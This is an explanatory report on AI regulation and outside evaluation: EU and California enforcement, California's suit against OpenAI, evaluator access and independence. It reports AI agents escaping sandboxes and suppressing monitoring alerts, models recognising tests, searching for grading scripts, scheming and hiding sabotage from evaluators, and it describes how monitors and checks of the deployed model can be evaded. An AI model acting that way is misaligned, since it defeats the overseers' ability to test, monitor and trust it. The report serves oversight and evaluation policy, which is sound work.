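Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over the documents the Act makes it keep, and any other information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for supplying incorrect information.

Suppose the Commission writes to Larkfield on 20 March, five days after the release, and asks for every biological test since 1 January, including the version of the model tested, the safeguards that were on and the time spent. If Larkfield leaves out the volunteers, its answer is incomplete. Article 101 allows a fine for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether deliberately or through negligence, even if the model has harmed no one. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million,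 whichever is higher, so Larkfield, with a turnover of €2 billion, could owe up to €60 million.

If the documents do not settle the matter, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can require access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The experts could repeat Larkfield's test with better elicitation and might find that the true count was 18, which Larkfield did not know. Neither of California's two techniques could reveal something the company has never known.

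How well these powers work depends on the officials who use them. Officials who requested tests of "the released model" would receive the 98% refusal rate and nothing about the February checkpoint. Evaluations also require people with the skills to run them. The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public could learn little from an inquiry even if officials learned a great deal.

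In the United States, developers can also challenge disclosure laws in court. xAI has sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries instead of suing. According to Sokhansanj's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Sokhansanj expects that developers could raise the same arguments against other transparency laws.

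A duty to publish seems more vulnerable to these arguments than the other techniques, because a ban on false statements does not by itself force anyone to publish, and a confidential answer to a regulator keeps trade secrets from rivals. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets if they keep the full text for five years and, as far as they can, describe and justify the redactions.

### The Midas Project's two allegations

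OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first model whose cybersecurity abilities OpenAI treated as "High" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model at that level and that OpenAI had released the model without them, in breach of SB 53. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards for models that had high cyber ability and could also work on their own for long periods. It did not believe the new model could work on its own for that long.

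OpenAI may well have intended this, but outsiders can judge only by the published words. If a company can decide what an unclear promise means after a release, the promise barely limits what it can do. A court could reject the company's interpretation, but only if the attorney general brought a case.

The second allegation, in September, is easier to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not mention any tiers. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken the law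 at least three times this year.

OpenAI told Forlini and her colleague that it was confident in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra's cyber abilities "Critical", the highest level. This is a fair answer if the two frameworks cover the same risks, but according to the Midas Project they do not, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI's defence is therefore weakest on loss of control, a danger its own agents had demonstrated in July.

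OpenAI may have done the assessments and assigned the missing tiers without publishing them, in which case the likely breach is a failure to publish what SB 53 requires. If it never assigned them, it would also have failed to follow its framework. The attorney general could find out by asking for the records. The size of a penalty would depend partly on how a court counted violations. One violation for each of the three releases would make the maximum $3 million, while one for each of the 12 missing tiers would make it $12 million, which OpenAI earns in less than three hours.

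### Investigations in Europe and the United States

The Midas Project has to infer what a company did from the company's published documents, but an investigating authority can also demand unpublished ones. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and has since made its first binding requests for information. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices in the United States, confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Neither the requests nor the investigation means that a company has broken the law.

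California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was also examining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, or in October, according to another account.

### California's suit against OpenAI

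On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, this was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions. A public nuisance is harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The caption does not cite SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the same two claims. The suit therefore appears to rest on general consumer and nuisance law. SB 53 could still apply indirectly, because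 violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for this case. Its list of critical incidents does not clearly include the Hugging Face attack, and its ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and a large developer's compliance with its own framework. The Unfair Competition Law has no such limits, so the state can challenge OpenAI's other assurances about testing without having to show a risk of death.

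The statements the state calls deceptive describe how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored the models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) strong enough to keep them from doing damage outside. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that the sandboxes were inadequate. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped.

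It matters whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May, which supports part of the state's account. But the people who wrote the public assurances may not have known about it. If they didn't, the assurances could still have been misleading, but they would be harder to call dishonest.

The California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In announcing the suit, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK points out that these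 are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count does not show how serious the incidents were, and the state says it did not get the details that would.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it obtained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. Four hundred of these penalties would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but they can add up quickly when a company repeats a misleading claim to a large audience. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, based on a count of individual deceptive communications.

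OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Google and Anthropic have had incidents of their own, which is a reason to ask why the state sued only one developer, but those incidents have no bearing on whether OpenAI's statements about its sandboxes were true. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

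The suit may also affect what developers volunteer in future. Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and a later paper on how more capable models become harder to supervise. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that candour gives prosecutors evidence. But the state is also suing over reassuring statements and incomplete answers, so saying little to the public or to investigators is also risky. Developers would have a clearer reason to be candid if California lowered penalties for those that report early and in full, but neither of the laws in the caption provides for this.

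Even if the state wins, outsiders might not get much more information. The nuisance claim concerns unsafe testing, and OpenAI could obey an order to test safely without publishing anything new. An order on the deception claim could stop the company from making particular assurances. To make OpenAI disclose future incidents, the court would have to order that specifically.

Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers of AI. It cites Anthropic's registration statement for its planned share sale, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic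 AI incident.

Securities law creates a different incentive from consumer law. A company selling shares can be liable to investors for omitting a material risk, so its lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, while a company selling a product would rather sound reassuring. A regulator could learn something by comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells customers. However, a warning that a disaster might be uninsurable is too general to show what any particular model can do.

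### Whether self-written frameworks reward vagueness

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini and her colleague that SB 53 only requires companies to follow their own rules, and that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Critics of self-written frameworks object that a company can reduce its risk of a breach by promising less.

Suppose Larkfield can promise either ten specific tests for each model or "appropriate testing", and would try to run the same ten tests either way. Under launch pressure, it has a 5% chance of missing each test. It would then average half a violation per release under the specific promise, which could cost up to $500,000 if the attorney general always found out, and almost none under the vague one. Its lawyers would therefore prefer the vague promise, although it would make Larkfield no safer.

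The record partly supports this objection. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself by saying that its own wording was ambiguous. xAI had set a precise limit on dishonesty, so everyone could see when one of its models exceeded it. If xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", nobody could have said that it broke its promise.

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the law does not allow an empty framework. A developer has to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, so the attorney general could challenge a document that contains none. Vague promises are also often easier to spot than broken ones, because customers and legislators can compare companies' frameworks. But this only helps if they punish vagueness, and they have done little so far to punish missing system cards. A $1 million penalty is also probably too small to make a company with billions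 in revenue rewrite its policies. If California raised the penalty to European levels without also setting minimum content, companies would have more reason to be vague.

OpenAI's framework of May 2026 is evidence against the simplest form of the objection. OpenAI wrote it after SB 53 took effect and made specific promises legally risky, yet the company still promised a tier for every model in four named risk categories. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, requires signatories to assess the same four risks. The most likely explanation is that the specific commitments came from the European rules and SB 53 then made them enforceable in California.

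A legislature could use the same combination deliberately. It could fix the list of risks and require a published result for each, while letting developers choose their tests, since tests go out of date faster than statutes do. A developer could still choose weak tests or set its thresholds too high. Catching that takes someone who can judge the tests, and several newer proposals would require an outside audit for this purpose.

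## What an outside evaluator is allowed to see and publish

An Illinois law that the governor signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). What an audit can establish depends on what the company lets the auditor see. An evaluator with only a customer's account can check very little of what Larkfield knows, but could check most of it if also allowed to read its records and question its staff.

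### Five levels of access

An evaluator who can only query the finished model sees what a customer sees. They can check Larkfield's refusal rate of 98% and look for requests that get past the safeguards, but they can't find out what the model could do for someone who had already got past them, so the result of the 14 volunteers stays hidden. The evaluator also needs the agent's usual tools, because an agent tested without them will look weaker than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

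If the evaluator had a version of the model without safeguards, it could repeat Larkfield's volunteer test, elicit more of the model's ability and perhaps get 18 instead of 14. Removing the safeguards wouldn't stop a model from recognising the test and holding back, though. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version from OpenAI, along with a guide to setting up the software in which OpenAI's coding agent runs. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published, so fairly deep access can come with weak publication rights.

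An evaluator needs the model's reasoning to look for that. Frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and customers often see only a summary. The raw text can reveal that a model suspected it was being tested or planned to mislead its user. METR had raw chains of thought from the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect and alter the calculations inside the model as it runs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need this access because testing only a model's outputs can miss latent risks. However, the written reasoning may not match what produced the answer, and researchers can interpret only some of the internal calculations. Neither source explains how the model acquired a bad habit.

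Training data and earlier checkpoints let an evaluator check whether a high score came from memorised questions, whether training rewarded cheating, and when a dangerous ability first appeared. At Larkfield, comparing the February checkpoint with the March release would show whether the biology team had tested a weaker model, but not why the team had only three days.

An evaluator would need access to Larkfield's documents, logs and staff to find the reason. That access is also the only way to discover the January lapse or the chief executive's refusal of a delay, and to check whether a report is complete and on time. But an evaluator who had the records and no access to the model could confirm only that Larkfield counted 14 correctly. The deeper levels of access therefore add to the shallower ones without replacing them.

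Time limits what outside evaluators can do. Their access before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days, and a short period leaves no time to design a new test when the first one fails.

### Assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Readers of an evaluation want to know how much confidence its result deserves, as well as what the evaluator could see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, is the founding framework of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, leads AVERI. The paper proposes rating confidence on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4.

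At AAL-1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and accepts much of the company's information without verifying it. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, examines how the company works as well as its models, and relies less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 move toward continuous checking, and at AAL-4 the auditor's conclusions should hold even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Rival governments would want this assurance before relying on an AI treaty. The framework treats AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, because AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on technology and institutions that still need development.

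Suppose an auditor spends two weeks at Larkfield and sees every document that Larkfield's lawyers hand over. The auditor has the deepest level of access, but assurance is low because the auditor couldn't tell if the lawyers had withheld a document. Publishing the assurance level would make it harder for a company to advertise the access without mentioning this weakness.

### Apollo Research's case against testing only the final checkpoint

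Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in September 2026 that an evaluator who tests only the final checkpoint cannot rule out scheming. A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The argument runs in five steps:

1. Developers use models inside the company before the final checkpoint exists, so a test of that checkpoint comes after the danger has begun.
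2. A model that can deceive, and can tell a test from real use, may behave well only in the test.
3. Good behaviour by the final checkpoint is therefore weak evidence against scheming. The training run offers better evidence, because it shows what training rewarded and how the model's behaviour changed.
4. Developers have this evidence but cannot publish it without giving away how they train, so outsiders have to take their conclusions on trust.
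5. An independent evaluator can read the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion.

Larkfield's engineers had used the February checkpoint for nearly five weeks before the release, so the first step describes Larkfield's case exactly. But that step is a stronger argument for earlier testing than for deeper access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests testing at intervals across a model's life, for example when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks or when a developer connects a released model to new tools. Larkfield could allow tests on that schedule without opening its training records.

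The case for opening the records to outside evaluators depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in tests, so evaluators need white-box access.

The third step is the weakest because it assumes that someone can recognise early scheming in a training record. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn. But it argues that finding scheming takes skills that building products does not, and that one outside group could develop those skills and use them at several developers. It adds that this works only if such reviews become normal. Apollo sells its expertise in this kind of work. That does not make the argument wrong, but a developer might reasonably ask for a successful example first.

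### Evidence that models recognise tests

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models searched for grading scripts during tests, using file names like "grader.py", and reasoned about how they would be graded. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, put awareness of being tested at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These figures are a year old and come from different models, so they don't establish a rate for the models of late 2026. More importantly, he found that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed this awareness and fell when they added it, so recognising the test was causing some of the good behaviour.

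When models can recognise tests, it is harder to tell whether a remedy works. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 and o4-mini to take fewer covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have confounded the results. Part of this roughly thirtyfold reduction could therefore be limited to tests.

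The incidents of 2026 are some newer evidence that models can tell exercises from reality in the middle of a task. According to their developers, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 both recognised that they had entered real systems, though only Gemini stopped. A model would need this ability to behave well for an examiner's benefit, though neither case shows a model doing so.

Suppose Larkfield's model would sabotage one in ten real tasks but never sabotages a task it recognises as a test. If it recognises no tests, an evaluator who runs 100 is almost certain to see sabotage. If it recognises 90% of them, it sabotages only 1% of tests, and the evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no sabotage. At 99% recognition, that chance rises to about 90%. Making the tests harder to recognise helps much more than running more tests of the same kind.

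### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software tracked steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official laboratory procedure, in which the wheels turn on rollers and nobody steers, the software ran the full emission controls. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't show what the cars emitted on the road.

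Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the truth only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to observe it in real use, by reading the logs of its work for the developer's own staff and what the monitoring systems flag. An evaluator with only a test account cannot do this. A model may also learn that someone reads its logs, a problem the West Virginia team did not face because the cars could not detect the instruments.

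Two other differences make the AI case harder. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception on purpose, and researchers later found it in the engine software's code. A model can learn to behave better in tests than in ordinary use without anyone intending it, and there is no line of code to find. A developer could then truthfully deny cheating while selling a model that behaves worse in use than it did in tests. AI evaluators do have one advantage, since they can run a model through the same situation thousands of times and change one clue at a time to see which one it reacts to.

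### Confirming that the tested model is the one in use

An outside evaluator may not be able to test the version of an AI model that customers use, whereas Volkswagen's regulators at least tested the car that customers bought. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly run the tests it needed to check the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

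Checking that the deployed model is the one the evaluator tested usually starts with a mathematical fingerprint. A function called a hash turns the file of a model's weights into a short string of characters that changes if even one weight changes. An evaluator could record the string for the model it tested in early March and compare it with the string for the model customers are using on 15 March. The fingerprint must also cover the filters, standing instructions and tools around the model, because a developer can greatly alter a system's behaviour without changing the weights.

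Confirming that the second string comes from the machines in use is difficult. An embedded evaluator could compute it on Larkfield's servers, but Larkfield could load a different model an hour later. An evaluator who keeps a reference copy could instead send the same questions to that copy and the deployed model and compare the answers statistically. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used this method on 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The comparison fails if the developer recognises the evaluator's questions and sends them to the approved model.

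Attested hardware offers a stronger check. A processor with a secret key built in computes the fingerprint of whatever software and weights it loads, signs the result and sends it to the evaluator, who can verify the signature without trusting the developer. Nvidia has offered this on its leading AI chips for several years, and Apple uses attested servers for some of its AI features. But the technology was designed mainly for customers who distrust a cloud provider or fear hackers. In an AI audit, the developer is the one who might cheat, and it has physical access to the servers. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with such access and under $1,000 of equipment could extract the keys from recent Intel and AMD processors and forge attestations. Attestation can therefore already catch mistakes and casual substitution, but stopping a determined developer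 would also take seals, cameras or inspections.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It can then prove that a particular answer came from those weights, again without revealing them. These proofs take a lot of computing time. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, a calculation that normally takes well under a second. Frontier models are far larger, and proving every answer is infeasible.

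Spot checks would take much less computation. Suppose Larkfield secretly used another model for 5% of requests. If it had to commit to every answer in advance, and the evaluator then picked 100 at random for it to prove, it would have a 99.4% chance of getting caught. At zkLLM's speed, the proofs would take 25 hours. This design is plausible for a small model, but an evaluator couldn't demand it from a frontier developer today.

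Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, therefore argue that outside evaluation has to protect the privacy of both sides. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by governments. Hiding the questions also makes it harder for a developer to prepare a special model for the evaluator.

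Perfect proof that the tested model is the deployed one would rule out a swapped model, but it would not address a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. Similar proof would not have caught Volkswagen, whose test cars and road cars ran the same test-detecting software.

### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) report its terms. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set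 out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the newsletter thezvi quotes Apollo's conditions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Members of its team whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a further assessment intended for early 2027 |
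| Open | Internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Closed | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Internal Slack messages, and any further access that OpenAI declines |
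| Choice of interviewees | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the closed subjects | OpenAI selects them | OpenAI approves them |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; no veto | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
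| May it say that something was withheld? | Yes, and whether it thinks the redaction was justified | Yes, and how the redaction affects its conclusions | Yes, if the restriction meaningfully affected its conclusions; it will also list requests for access that OpenAI declined |

OpenAI's other two assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with access to checkpoints, records of what the model did and the alerts it set off. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and OpenAI has agreed in principle to let it assess the company's monitoring more broadly. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire's role is closer to supplementation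 than to an independent check.

Anthropic's generous terms apply only to METR. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier may publish without approval but see less than METR. Six people are also a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell has a point about the volume of documents, but six people who can choose where to look can still find things that nobody volunteered.

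The last row of the table matters because an evaluator who may say "we saw important evidence here and cannot show it to you" can tell readers that the evidence exists and that the report leaves it out. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research did not have this right in their summer pilot at OpenAI, so OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Transluce are an improvement on this point.

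METR has already used the right at Anthropic, in a separate project that began before the embedded arrangement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table then shows which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Outsiders cannot check the conclusions, but these disclosures show them how much they have to take on trust.

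### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say OpenAI's November terms are nothing like that, and Transluce likewise calls its own access "not comparable". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

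Apollo also may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield told an assessor about the January lapse under these terms. Unless the engineer was on Larkfield's list, the company would hear about the conversation beforehand. The assessor could publish the engineer's account only if Larkfield confirmed it or a log proved it. If Larkfield refused to confirm it, the assessor could report the refusal, which would protect readers somewhat but do little to encourage the engineer to speak up.

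Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI's announcement supports part of this criticism. In a footnote, OpenAI describes METR's scope as "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator checking this could have found out whether OpenAI had assigned the risk tiers missing from its system cards.

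Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired along with two other safety researchers, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He knew the earlier negotiations well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, but he also has a grievance against the company.

OpenAI responds that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI also points out that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the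 White House accord.

OpenAI's programme probably satisfies the accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator of the company's controls, but it does not satisfy Altman's pledge. The programme is still worth having on these terms, because no law required OpenAI to let in four groups with serious expertise, and their access is far better than a customer's. OpenAI and Transluce both intend Transluce's next assessment to have broader and deeper access, so it will be an early test of OpenAI's claim that this is only a first phase.

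### Security and trade secrets

Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals, which is plausible given that METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic keeps its model architecture closed for this reason, though it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when a risk assessment needs them. METR's team at Anthropic also works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These precautions directly address the risk of leaks and do little to hinder the evaluation.

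Anthropic defended its heavy redactions on different grounds. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish says that explaining exactly what is driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is sound for a particular training method, but too convenient if a company extends it to every fact about what its models can do, since almost any such fact might help a competitor a little.

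Some delay before publication is easier to defend. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. If assessors published a flaw in a monitoring system before it was repaired, an attacker could exploit it immediately. The delay should end on a fixed date, because otherwise the company could postpone an embarrassing report by postponing the repair.

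Limiting what an evaluator publishes generally does less harm than limiting what it sees. If Larkfield removed details of its training method from a report, the evaluator would still have taken them into account. But the evaluator would not learn of the lapse if Larkfield withheld the January logs, so neither the report nor its conclusion would reflect it. This makes a developer's control over whom the evaluator interviews one of the hardest restrictions to justify on grounds of secrecy. Anthropic protects its secrets by putting certain subjects off limits, which leaves employees free to raise anything else. A list of approved interviewees excludes people with something awkward to say, even if it involves no trade secret.

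OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models also goes further than secrecy requires. A company has good reason not to announce an unreleased product, but OpenAI could protect that secrecy by delaying publication until release or by allowing only a statement of risk without technical details. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some directors will learn about the internal models even though the public will not. The committee could press managers to act, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

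An evaluator can still publish bad news when the company has redaction rights. Anthropic had the same rights over METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and METR still published a disagreement with the company. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to decide whose judgement to trust, which is easier if the evaluator does not depend on the company.

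## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator with full access to Larkfield's records may still write a lenient report if Larkfield can replace it next year. An evaluator's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who can dismiss it, and what its staff own or hope to earn later. An evaluator can easily be independent in one of these respects but not another.

### The parts of independence

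According to NPR, METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, but the companies let it use their products without charging it for all the computing power. METR has disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It is less independent in how it is selected than in how it is paid, because Anthropic and OpenAI each chose to give it access and could refuse next time. Taxpayers fund Britain's AISI and no developer can dismiss its staff, but it also depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

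Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would supply embedded evaluators. Another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's tools. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this. If its evaluators displeased Anthropic, Accenture could lose the adoption work, which is the larger business, even if the evaluation fee were secure.

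An evaluator's staff can have interests that the evaluator doesn't share. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, and that these recruits may hold shares in their former employers that they can't sell for some time. Suppose an evaluator's lead biologist used to work at Larkfield and still holds $3 million of its shares. If an unfavorable report lowered the share price by 5%, she would lose $150,000. She may also hope to return to Larkfield, which a register of shareholdings wouldn't show.

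Personal ties are even harder to remove. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some staff of AI developers, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

### Opinion shopping

A developer that selects its own evaluator can look for a favourable one. Suppose a developer called Larkfield has an unsafe model, and five honest and fairly competent evaluators would each fail it 80% of the time, independently of one another. If a regulator assigns one of them at random, the model passes 20% of the time. If Larkfield can try all five and choose which result to publish, it gets a pass unless all five fail the model. The chance that all five fail it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so Larkfield gets a pass about 67% of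 the time.

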